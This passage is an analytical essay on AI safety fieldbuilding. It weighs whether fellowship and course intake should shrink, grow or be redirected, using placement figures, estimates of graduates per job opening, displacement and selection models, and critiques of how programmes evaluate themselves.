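# Should entry-level AI safety training be scaled back or redirected?

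## Training programmes, the jobs that follow and the positions in dispute

AI safety is a field of research, policy and organisational work that aims to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. A few dozen people worked in it full time in 2017 and more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Some of that growth came from entry-level training: introductory courses, bootcamps and mentored fellowships for people who have not yet held a job in AI safety. Fellowships alone will probably produce more than 2,000 graduates in 2026, several for each job that opens. People in the field disagree about whether to respond by admitting fewer newcomers, admitting more, preparing them for other kinds of work, or spending the money on mentors and hiring.

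Nearly everyone who has published figures on the question runs, funds or has attended a training programme. For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) gathered the posts and documents she could find on hiring needs and training routes from a period of about three years. She warns that her review relies heavily on a few prolific sources, above all MATS, the best-known fellowship. She has held a fellowship herself and had spent four months around the field when she published.

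### From first course to first job

A common starting point is an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021, runs courses on AI safety and helps its students look for work in the field. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot's staff of seven has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000, or about one in seven, now have full-time AI safety roles.

People who want to do technical work can next attend a bootcamp. ARENA teaches machine learning skills over five weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace. Its eighth round, in May and June 2026, began with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on the internal workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), tests of what models can do, and a project of their own. ARENA received 571 applications for the round, up from about 370 for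 the previous one. It admitted 27 people and housed them for the duration, and 26 finished.

ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme", and its participants' backgrounds support that description. Twelve of the 26 participants had doctorates or were working towards them, and eight came from AI safety work or another fellowship. Six of those who finished had a full-time AI safety job starting within four months, but all six had the offer before the bootcamp began. Another six were in a hiring process, and eight were applying for jobs.

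Fellowships are the training step closest to employment. They last weeks or months and are often paid, and each newcomer does a project under a mentor. MATS runs for twelve weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Each fellow also has a research manager, who supervises progress and planning but doesn't necessarily set the research direction. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 for the autumn 2026 cohort. It also covers housing, meals and travel, and provides a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month in non-technical tracks and up to $16,000 in technical ones. A fellow who uses the full computing budget therefore costs about $43,000 or $67,000 over three months, before rent, food, flights and staff. Fellows can also apply for an extension of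 six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply get one.

Donors fund these programmes. MATS says it could not run its upcoming programmes without support from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. If so, a decision by that funder could change the size of the intake more than any argument among the programmes.

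A fellowship helps people get hired mainly by earning them a reference. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025 and concluded that direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, counts for more than credentials, interviews or publications. A fellowship gives a mentor three months to form an opinion of the fellow.

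Many fellows seem to enter advanced programmes without having taken the earlier steps. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships and found that only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand. Of the 218 MATS profiles, seven showed a direct link with ARENA and thirteen with SPAR, a programme of mentored projects. Clay cautions that people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles, so the true overlap is larger.

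### Four positions on intake

The case for a smaller intake rests on absorption, the number of newcomers the field can employ and supervise in a year. If programmes train more people than that, the extra graduates have nowhere to use what they learned. It is hard to find a named advocate with a detailed plan for cuts. By 2023, critics were already complaining that programmes produced more aspiring alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) than there were jobs or further training places. Kidd (2023) listed this among the criticisms he meant to answer in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. Ryan Kidd speaks for MATS, so this is the position as an opponent framed it.

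More recently, the argument has come up mostly in comments. When *TilmanR's Shortform* called for more new programmes, a commenter objected that the field lacks the funding for paid positions. The commenter wrote that graduates without a job in prospect would probably lose most of their skills or drop out, "nullifying the effort put into training them".

Those who would keep or enlarge the intake are easier to identify. 80,000 Hours points out that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both money and staff. It also argues that the best performers are so much more productive than their peers that finding a few more of them justifies a wide search. MATS has moved to three fellowships a year in order to expand, and ARENA plans to scale up soon. TilmanR doubts that even an ambitious expansion of MATS would produce enough researchers, and wants programmes for groups that the present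 ones rarely reach, such as debaters, quantitative traders and open-source programmers. All of these advocates have a stake in the question, including TilmanR, who helped organise the first round of the Pivotal fellowship.

Others accept the amount of training but object to its content. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, which runs a workspace in the San Francisco Bay Area, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows but only about 300 non-research fellows will train in 2026. The two organisations have started a residency for generalists, who run programmes, operations or organisations rather than specialising in research. Zurek similarly argues that further programmes would still be worth having if they recruited more senior people or trained people for posts that employers cannot fill. Kidd wants more people to found organisations.

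The remaining position is that the shortage comes after training, in mentors, managers and competent hiring. Its main support is Teichman's interviews for MATS, in which interviewees described organisations that lack the senior staff to develop the juniors already arriving. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. It cites accounts of 670 applications for a single post and of posts that stayed empty for months, and attributes part of the waste to slow and poorly designed hiring. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety?*, a participant in the generalist residency makes a related point about retention, that a programme can easily report another cohort of thirty but has no comparable way to report one person who stayed effective for five years under a decent manager. None of these three sources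 calls for taking money away from training, which is a contestable inference from their diagnosis.

The camps overlap considerably. MATS is enlarging its intake, has opened a track for founders and fieldbuilders, and published the interviews that identify supervision as the constraint. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, saw employers rejecting many able applicants and drew the opposite conclusion from those who would cut training. He called for more organisations in *There should be more AI safety orgs* and said he would also welcome more training programmes. A surplus of graduates does not by itself show whether to train fewer people or create more jobs, though its size affects how urgent the choice is.

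### Applications, places and graduates

In November 2025, Kidd said that fellow applications at MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, mentor applications 2.2-fold and "deployed research talent" 1.25-fold. Kidd did not define "deployed research talent", which could refer to MATS alumni or to the whole field. If those rates held for three years, fellow applications would be almost six times as high and deployed talent about twice as high. The faster growth in mentor applications seems inconsistent with the reported scarcity of mentors, unless many applicants are not ready to mentor.

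The number of applications is a poor measure of how many people apply, since one person can apply to many programmes and apply again the next year. Acceptance rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. In research she had not yet published, Zurek found rates below 3% at many fellowships. An applicant to ten such programmes, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one offer. Real chances are not independent, because the same few candidates tend to impress every programme, but the low rates partly reflect how many applications each person submits.

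The two programmes described above are less selective than Zurek's figure suggests. MATS made offers to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.5%. A little under 5% of ARENA's applicants started the programme.

Zurek finds that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. A programme can reject 97% of its applicants and still have empty places if its staff believe that those applicants fall below the required standard. Zurek suspects that programmes also reject some good applicants, because reviewers with thousands of applications can spend little time on each, and even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later performance. This matters to the dispute over intake because adding places to a programme that already leaves some unfilled would do little to increase the number of graduates.

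Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Her figure agrees with the one from Kairos and Constellation, but both may well come from the same count, and she does not list the programmes behind hers. She also counts roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and her best guess is that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds. It is unclear how many of those graduates are also included in the larger total.

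### How many graduates for each opening

For comparison, the fullest recent count of the field, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, with 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The compiler listed organisations and estimated the relevant staff at each from its website. Readers pointed out that the count included some staff at broad institutes who don't work on risks from advanced AI, and omitted academics and company researchers who do safety work under another name.

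BlueDot's alumni figure suggests that the count is low. If nearly 1,000 of its alumni have full-time AI safety roles, they would make up about nine-tenths of a field of 1,100. Either BlueDot has taught almost everybody in the field, or its definition of an AI safety role is much wider than the compiler's. There does not seem to be a newer count done with similar care. Zurek looked for a reliable total for 2026, did not find one, and added it to her list of things someone should publish. In a looser remark from spring 2026, people who run talent programmes put the field at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles.

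As a rough estimate, a field of 1,100 people growing by 25% a year adds 275 jobs annually. That growth rate matches Kidd's figure for deployed talent and is slightly above the 21% a year that the 2025 count gives for technical staff. If 5 to 10% of existing staff also leave each year and employers replace them, another 55 to 110 jobs open, for a total of 330 to 385. The 5 to 10% is an assumption, because nobody seems to have measured how many leave. With 2,000 to 2,500 completions, there are roughly five to eight for each opening.

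The result depends heavily on the headcount, as the same sum with larger fields shows.

| Full-time staff | New places at 25% growth | Replacements at 5–10% | Openings a year | Fellowship completions per opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 275 | 55–110 | 330–385 | 5.2–7.6 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 100–200 | 600–700 | 2.9–4.2 |
| 3,000 | 750 | 150–300 | 900–1,050 | 1.9–2.8 |

Faster growth would also lower the ratio. The same compiler estimated that the field had about 400 people in 2022, which implies growth of 40% a year since then, although part of the rise may come from a more complete list. At 40% growth, a field of 1,100 would have 495 to 550 openings, and the ratio would be between 3.6 and 5.1.

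The number of completions is also higher than the number of people looking for work. Clay found that 11.1% of the fellows in his data went on to another fellowship, and removing that share leaves 1,780 to 2,220 people. Others return to a degree. No figure covers this across programmes, but ten of ARENA's 26 participants were students when they joined, eight of them doctoral students. If one in five of those remaining goes back to university, 1,420 to 1,780 people would be looking for a job that year.

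Universities, government bodies and company teams outside the count also hire. If they double the number of openings, the total is between 660 and 770. Experienced people who never did a fellowship will take some of these posts, though. The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), an automated tally of 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026, found that only 6%, about four roles, were open to early-career applicants and that 46% had an explicitly senior title. But the sample is tiny, and it omits the large AI companies and posts that employers fill through their networks. Some fellows are also not juniors, such as ARENA's twelve doctoral participants. So the share of openings that fellowship graduates can win must be well above 6%. If it is half, 330 to 385 openings are available to them, and the corrected ratio is about four to five people for each.

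That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. With 3,000 staff and graduates taking every opening, there are fewer than two graduates per post. With 1,100 staff, no outside employers and graduates taking only a quarter of the openings, there are fifteen or more per post. To absorb one year's job-seekers at 25% growth, the field would need about 8,000 to 12,000 full-time staff if graduates took half the openings, or 4,000 to 6,000 if they took all of them. The claim that fellowships produce more people than the field hires is therefore fairly secure, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

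The calculation may underestimate the number of new jobs because it uses a fixed growth rate of 25%, which is what the field achieved with the people and money it had. More funding or better graduates might raise that rate. The calculation also underestimates competition for those jobs because it covers a single year. People who find nothing in 2026 will compete with the graduates of 2027, as will fellows whose extensions run out.

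### Why programmes can still report that most alumni stay

Such a surplus seems hard to reconcile with fellowships' published placement figures. Before its summer 2026 round, MATS had trained 446 fellows and reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the area. By August 2026, it had 631 alumni and put the share working in safety or security at 75% of those who graduated before 2026. The fall could mean that recent graduates are finding it harder to get jobs, but the two figures cover different cohorts, and MATS does not explain for either figure how it traced people or what work it counted.

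A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 does little to settle the matter. It had 123 respondents, and MATS describes them as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The results are also inconsistent, with 83% to 100% of respondents at an AI safety organisation in the breakdown by cohort but 50% to 80% or more in the accompanying summary. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on what the programme achieves, which seems right.

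Clay also arrived at about 80%, across all nine fellowships. He and Zurek both advise caution with that number, which Clay calls directional. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement of who counted as working in AI safety. His profiles include current participants and cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. One commenter noticed that he had found 218 MATS alumni when MATS claimed 446, and suggested that people who had left the field were more likely to have dropped the fellowship from their profiles.

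The alumni missing from Clay's data could change the result substantially. If Clay's profiles cover half of all alumni, the true share still in the field could be anywhere from 40%, if everyone missing has left, to 90%, if everyone missing has stayed. If the profiles cover only a third, the range is 27% to 93%. Neither extreme is plausible, but a true share of 60% or 70% would fit the data. Zurek thinks the share across all late-stage fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes.

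Even if MATS's 80% is accurate, there could still be a large surplus of graduates, because a programme that selects strong candidates and has a good reputation with employers fills the available jobs first. Suppose there are 350 openings in a year and 2,000 graduates, and one prestigious programme places 80 of its 100 graduates. The other 1,900 graduates compete for the remaining 270 openings, and 14% of them succeed. Across the field, about five in six graduates have no AI safety job.

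When fellows enter the job market affects their placement as much as their programme's prestige does. Eighty per cent of 446 is about 357 people, whom MATS trained over four years, so they needed around 90 jobs a year. A field with 330 to 385 annual openings could easily supply that. MATS now takes about 120 fellows per cohort and runs three cohorts a year. Placing 75% of those 360 fellows would take 270 openings a year, or between 70 and 82% of the basic estimate for the whole field, before counting placements from any other fellowship. If every fellowship matched the 80% that Clay found, employers would have to hire 1,600 to 2,000 graduates from the class of 2026, which is more people than worked in the entire field according to the 2025 count.

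## What one more trainee adds

Training another graduate can be worthwhile even when several compete for each opening, because the newcomer may be much better than the person an employer would otherwise have hired, or may create jobs for other people. Advocates of a large intake often cite what they call the multiplier effect. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, compares spending a short time on AI safety work with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of the friend's career. Recruiting the friend almost doubles the person's lifetime contribution, because it adds a whole career and takes little time away from the person's own work.

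Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours, and that gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She says the argument for recruiting assumes that the direct work the recruiter gives up is not too valuable, and that it is feasible to change the careers of similarly talented people. The argument also assumes, though she does not list this, that the field has a use for the recruit. A recruit who trains for AI safety and then takes a job that an equally good applicant would have filled adds nothing to the total work done in the field.

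Bergal's main recommendation is for people who can already get jobs in the field. She thinks many recent hires at organisations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help build recruiting and training organisations, and would have more impact doing that. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told her he didn't know how many of them could do this, but that those who could should strongly consider it. Someone could agree with all this and still want fewer fellowship places, because Bergal's list of useful projects includes workshops for policymakers and programmes for mid-career professionals.

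80,000 Hours calculates that if BlueDot's courses made each of its nearly 1,000 alumni in AI safety roles about 10% more likely to join the field, its seven staff would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. This counts each career in full, as if nobody else would have filled the post. If somebody 90% as good would have filled each one, the gain would be equivalent to about ten careers.

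### The value of a training place

A simple formula for the value of one more place is

V = Δp × (q − r) − c − m

Here Δp is how much the programme raises the trainee's chance of entering the field, and q is the value of the work they would do there. The term r is the value of the work done by the person the employer would otherwise have hired, which is zero if the post would have stayed empty or never existed. The programme costs c, and m is the value of the mentor's time.

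Suppose a fellowship raises a fellow's chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points, and a fellow who enters does work worth $1.5 million over several years. The programme costs $60,000, roughly what MATS can spend on one fellow's stipend and computing, and the mentor's time is worth $20,000. All of these numbers except the programme cost are invented, but they show how much depends on r.

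| Who would otherwise do the job | Fellow's advantage (q − r) | Expected gain | Net value of the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1,500,000 | $300,000 | +$220,000 |
| Someone half as good | $750,000 | $150,000 | +$70,000 |
| Someone 90% as good | $150,000 | $30,000 | −$50,000 |
| Someone equally good | $0 | $0 | −$80,000 |

On these figures, the fellowship place is worth its cost only if the alternative hire would have done less than about 73% as much as the fellow.

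The runner-up for a job also goes on to do something else. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* describes a fuller calculation that includes the effects on other jobs. A runner-up may take another AI safety post, whose own runner-up takes a third, until somebody leaves the field or fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. If the number of jobs is fixed, the field gains the difference between what the new entrant contributes and what the last person pushed out would have contributed. That person may be much weaker than anyone on the original shortlist, so comparing the new entrant with the immediate runner-up can understate the gain.

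Programmes can also improve people who would have entered the field anyway, or bring them in sooner. Kidd says the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that being the decisive factor in their hiring is a secondary goal. But if the number of jobs is fixed, a fellow who arrives six months early takes a post that somebody else would have held for those six months.

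How a fellowship helps its fellows therefore matters. Of the 123 respondents to the 2025 alumni survey, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with providing professional connections and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. Better skills raise q, but a stronger CV mainly affects which candidate gets a given post. A mentor's reference may also help the employer choose well.

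### Fixed jobs and jobs that multiply

Displacement occurs when a trained candidate takes a job that another able candidate would otherwise have filled. If employers have a fixed number of posts, displacement removes most of the gain from training one more person. Much more of the gain remains if funders and employers create posts because good candidates exist, or if some graduates start organisations. For the fellow in the table whose alternative is 90% as good, the average advantage would rise from $150,000 to $420,000 if one such fellow in five led to a job that would not otherwise exist. The place would then roughly break even.

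Todd (2015) argued in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often leaves it unfilled because no suitable substitute is available. This is one reason to expect less displacement. It was a retreat for 80,000 Hours, which had made replaceability one of its key ideas. AI safety posts that stay empty for months fit his account. 80,000 Hours still reports a large gap between the best and second-best candidates for many jobs. However, it says that organisations struggle to fill senior posts in particular, and most new fellows are not competing for those.

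In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) measured displacement directly in another labour market by testing job-placement assistance for young, educated jobseekers in France. They randomly set the share of jobseekers assigned to the programme at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% in each of 235 local labour markets, then randomly chose who would receive the offer. Varying the share let them see whether unassisted jobseekers did worse where more of their competitors had help. An ordinary trial would have compared people with and without help in the same city, and so counted a job taken from an unassisted rival as a gain.

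Crépon and colleagues found that people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job after eight months. But they also found that the gains soon faded and came partly at the expense of other jobseekers, so the net benefit was very small. Other jobseekers lost out most in weak labour markets and where participants competed mainly with other educated workers.

Junior AI safety research looks like that kind of market, with perhaps four or five fellowship graduates for each opening they could win. But the comparison is loose, because fellowships teach research skills as well as helping people find work, and because much of the demand for their graduates depends on philanthropic budgets, which could grow if donors saw more people worth funding. The French results are a good reason to expect some displacement, but a poor basis for estimating how much.

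### Choosing from more candidates

Even with a fixed number of jobs, a larger pool lets employers hire better people. Suppose employers fill 10 posts from 100 candidates, ability is normally distributed, and they can observe it perfectly. The ten best candidates would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With 200 candidates, they would average about 2.06, so doubling the pool raises the average ability of hires by about 0.31 standard deviations.

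Employers can't observe ability perfectly. If their assessments correlate at 0.5 with ability, the gain halves to about 0.15. It takes 100 extra candidates to produce that improvement in ten people. Doubling the pool again, to 400, would take another 200 candidates and add about 0.14.

The figure of 0.5 is plausible for applications to fellowships. MATS (2026) found that what applicants submit explains at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The 25% loosely summarizes the results in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which were 8%, 34% and 26% for three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. Those results imply correlations of 0.28 to 0.58, and a gain of 0.09 to 0.18 standard deviations from doubling the pool. The samples are small and include only people MATS admitted, which tends to make applications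 look less informative than they are across all applicants. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, application scores did not predict how 87 people did on a separate work test, but that sample had the same limitations.

The gain is larger if a few people produce most of the value. If each additional standard deviation of ability adds output equal to 20% of the average person's, and assessments correlate 0.5 with ability, doubling the pool raises the output of the ten hires by about 3%. If each standard deviation instead multiplies output by 2.7, the same doubling raises their output by about 16%. The extra hundred candidates probably include one or two exceptional people, and under the second assumption each of them produces as much as many ordinary hires. A staff member at ML4Good, which runs training courses, expects that the best three participants in a course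 of fifteen will often have more impact than the other twelve combined, though he calls the evidence for this circumstantial.

To benefit from exceptional people, employers have to recognise them. MATS concludes that application scores can at best identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, and that "fine-grained ranking within the top quintile is largely guesswork". Better assessment could therefore be as valuable as more candidates. With 100 candidates for ten posts, raising the correlation between assessment scores and job performance from 0.5 to 0.59 improves the average hire as much as doubling the pool. Three months with a mentor may well raise the correlation by more than that. If so, part of a fellowship's value lies in sorting candidates, whether or not it changes anyone's career.

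### The funder's survey

Bergal relies mainly on surveys her team ran in 2020 and 2023 for the premise that recruiting works. The respondents already worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In the 2023 survey, the team asked them to list, unprompted, the four most important influences on their career. Bergal reports that 60% of the 329 people in the results named at least one programme or organisation the team was funding.

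Bergal says that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that recruit and train people. That probably raised the figure. If half the respondents came through such organisations and 80% of them named a grantee, an overall figure of 60% would mean that 40% of the other half did. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. Bergal says that her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but she gives no corrected figure.

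The survey also left out people who attended the same programmes and then went into other work, so it can't show how often a programme changes someone's career. People who name an influence might have made the same choice without it. Bergal collected testimonials from people whose work she rates highly, and even some of these suggest that the person would have entered the field anyway, but later. Catherine Brewer, now at Coefficient Giving, thinks that having people around her at Oxford who took AI safety seriously may have brought her in about six months sooner. Julian Hazell, a colleague of Brewer's, credits a grant and a fellowship with starting his career but says he would probably have reached AI governance eventually. Marius Hobbhahn makes a much stronger claim, that Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

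Very little of the 60% concerns the kind of training now in dispute. University groups were mentioned most often, with 82 mentions, followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 and conferences on effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways to do good, with 38. Redwood's bootcamps had seven mentions, MATS had six and the online version of BlueDot's introductory course had five. At most 18 of the 329 respondents, or 5.5%, named any of those three. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when fellowships were much smaller, so the low count doesn't show that fellowships fail to change careers. But the 60% is weak evidence on whether to add fellowship places in 2026. 80,000 Hours cites the same survey as evidence that fieldbuilding works, but it receives money from Coefficient Giving and was one of the organisations respondents named most often.

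### Studies of the programmes

MATS has asked its fellows what they would have done without the program. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they might have done it with one. In the same survey, 21% said they might have worked for a technology company on something unrelated. Fellows could choose several answers, so between 24% and 37% said they might have done alignment research anyway.

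In a later survey of alumni, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, according to Kidd. In answer to a separate question, 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The figures are about two years old, and Kidd says MATS is preparing an update.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) is the most detailed independent criticism of this evidence. Laura Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist new to AI safety. She has no connection with the programmes, though she offers to help design a better study. She points out that only 46% of MATS alumni answered the survey and that combining "possibly" with "probably" hides how confident they were. She gives most weight to the 30% of alumni who said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues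 that people this committed are the most likely to have found another way into the field. MATS may therefore be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as an effect of the programme.

BlueDot tried more explicitly to separate the two. For *2022 AI alignment course impact*, its staff looked up the 342 people admitted to the 2022 course, which cost about £440 per person, and judged that 18 had already been working on AI safety when they were admitted. A forum summary of the study, *2022 AI alignment course*, reports that 105 more people were working on it later. BlueDot credited the course with the entry of about 20 of them and thought it had sped up the entry of the other 85. The course therefore cost about £1,400 for each additional person in the field, but about £7,500 for each person whose entry BlueDot attributed to it.

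That is cheap if the 20 people filled posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. But BlueDot reached the figure of 20 by its own judgement, without a comparison group, and did not allow for the displacement of other candidates. Jamie Bernardi, who ran AI Safety Fundamentals at BlueDot, wrote in 2024 that people take these courses because they are already interested, so the organisers can never know which of their later steps the course caused.

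None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and the Anthropic Fellows programme, had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. Thomas-Walters used AI to find the programmes' published results, then checked each figure herself. After she published, ML4Good released an assessment with a response rate and a cost per outcome, and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times, but it has not released those investigations.

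Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed, since the two groups should be about equally able. Programmes already hold the scores, and researchers could look up who was working full time in AI safety 18 months later. Small cohorts make this difficult. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. If roughly half of each group later worked in AI safety, a comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more. Combining three cohorts of that size would lower the threshold to about 13 points.

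The ML4Good staff member objects that such a study would miss the few outstanding participants for whom he thinks the programme mainly exists. Thomas-Walters replies that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She accepts that her method would not show whether a programme should exist at all, but thinks it would help decide whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, which is closer to the dispute over intake.

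Displacement would distort even a well-run comparison of this kind. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone who narrowly missed a place on the programme, the study counts one success for the programme and none for the comparison group, although the field has one employee either way. Crépon and colleagues could detect this because they had 235 separate labour markets, whereas AI safety employers recruit from much the same pool. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else reached the final round and what they would have done if that person had not applied. None of the 17 programmes has published such evidence. The closest she found came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements of people the employer was not otherwise considering. These placements show that 80,000 Hours changed who got the job, but not how good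 the next candidate would have been.

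## Whether a larger intake lowers quality or backfires

Displacement can cancel the benefit of training one more person, but some critics argue that extra trainees can leave the field worse off. According to Kidd's November 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, an influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the quality of the field. Kidd cites the memo as an example of the field's aversion to growth, but he describes it in only half a sentence and does not say who wrote it. He declares a conflict of interest and describes the post as "a lot of hot takes".

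On 4 May 2023, Kidd replied to such critics on behalf of MATS on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues in public. He addressed the shortage of jobs, as well as complaints that programmes supply people who end up making AI more capable and that they fill the field with naive or overly deferential views. He called these concerns real and important. But in 2025 he wrote that he didn't really understand the concern about dilution, and several people who know MATS at first hand tried to explain it to him.

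### Newcomers who learn from other newcomers

A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* compared a fast-growing field to "Eternal September", a term from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. New students joined Usenet each September and learned its customs from existing users, until internet providers began bringing in newcomers all year round in 1993. The commenter argued that new people in a slowly growing field have time to absorb its knowledge and pass it on, but that if the field grows too fast, there are too few experienced people to learn from.

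Kidd responds that even if introductory courses attract many weak candidates, later stages can filter them out. Grantmakers and selective programmes such as ARENA and MATS can keep their standards high, forums can moderate more strictly, and funders can slow growth as a last resort. He also doubts that growth must lower average quality, since most clever people don't yet work on AI safety. Even if the average fell, he would expect the field to achieve more in total.

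The effect of a larger intake on quality depends heavily on where the newcomers end up. On the basic estimate of 330 to 385 hires a year, newcomers would make up at most 24 to 28% of the field's staff at the end of the year. That is a large share, but employers set it, and cutting fellowship places would hardly change it. Newcomers make up a much larger share outside the workplace. Research fellowships alone will produce about two graduates in 2026 for each person in the 2025 headcount, and introductory courses reach many more people. Dilution should therefore show up first in local groups, online forums and applicant pools.

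The commenter argues, roughly, that people need strong peers to develop, so an influx of weaker members into local groups could harm good candidates before they reach a selective programme. The commenter also objects that filtering takes money and skilled people's time, and leads reviewers to overlook good applicants. The time required seems manageable. If MATS spent half an hour of skilled labour on each of its 2,200 applications for summer 2026, it would need 1,100 hours, or a little over six months of one person's work, to choose about 120 fellows. The harm to local groups could be more serious, but nobody in the discussion offers evidence that members of large groups learn less than members of small ones.

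Kidd points out that the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year without apparent concern for dilution. The comparison is weak because a company can tell from its products and revenue whether its new staff are useful, while AI safety organisations often can't tell for years whether their research helped. Another commenter, Cleo, adds that AI companies find selection easier, partly because they care less about whether recruits share a mission.

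Who teaches a course may matter more than how many people attend. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that the recruiting drives of 2022 and 2023 gave organisers a reason to neglect the soundness of their arguments. It adds that many of those organisers were not experts in AI safety or machine learning. Reducing a course's intake would not fix that lack of expertise if the same people still taught it.

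In 2023 MATS relied on teaching to address the problem. According to Kidd, fellows had to write a research plan one month into the in-person programme, naming the threat they were working on and explaining how their project would reduce it. MATS put fellows with different mentors together in housing and discussion groups, and told fellows to learn their mentors' views without simply adopting them. These measures are better suited to excessive deference than to naivety. Someone who knows too little of the field's reasoning needs more instruction from experienced people, which encouragement to disagree with a mentor doesn't provide.

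MATS also required background knowledge equivalent to an introductory course, but it may have dropped that requirement. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen recalls having to take an online course in AI safety fundamentals before the fourth MATS cohort, but not before the eighth. Kidd says MATS has often tried workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, but fellows were less interested in them than in seminars. A compulsory course before the programme would be cheap and would address dilution more directly than cutting fellowship places. The case for a smaller intake on these grounds is strongest for introductory courses and local groups, and only where experienced teachers are scarce.

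### Applicants who learn to look suitable

Oliver Habryka disputes Kidd's confidence in filtering. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and has evaluated grant applications for the Long-Term Future Fund. He argues that people whom a programme tries to filter out feel that the field owes them resources and learn to produce whatever reviewers reward, which makes every method of judging people less informative. In the worst case, he says, organised groups try to weaken the field's judgement so that they can get in.

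Habryka compares this to a lemons market, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad. Buyers offer only an average price, so sellers of good products withdraw and average quality falls. In AI safety, reviewers who have seen many polished but empty applications would start to distrust all polished ones, making it harder for sincere applicants to stand out. He also cites elite universities, where he says people who would not have been there in earlier decades push for looser admission standards and inflated grades.

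Kidd replied that MATS had raised its standards with every programme for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower them, though he allowed that the pressure might come later. His reply answers the part of Habryka's argument about lobbying, but not the part about applicants who adapt to the tests. A fieldbuilder in the same discussion noted that banks, consultancies and trading firms also attract many applicants who study the criteria, and that these firms seem to cope. The fieldbuilder conceded that AI safety organisations have poorer feedback on whether someone is doing useful work or just looks good.

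As evidence of rising standards, Kidd reported that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. But an acceptance rate falls when applications grow faster than places, whether the additional applicants are strong or weak, and it doesn't measure how well the programme chooses among them.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the other two quantities. Suppose applicants' ability is normally distributed and the programme admits those with the highest scores. The table gives the average ability of the people admitted, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

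| Acceptance rate | Scores correlate 0.5 with ability | Scores correlate 0.25 with ability |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 4.3% | 1.06 | 0.53 |

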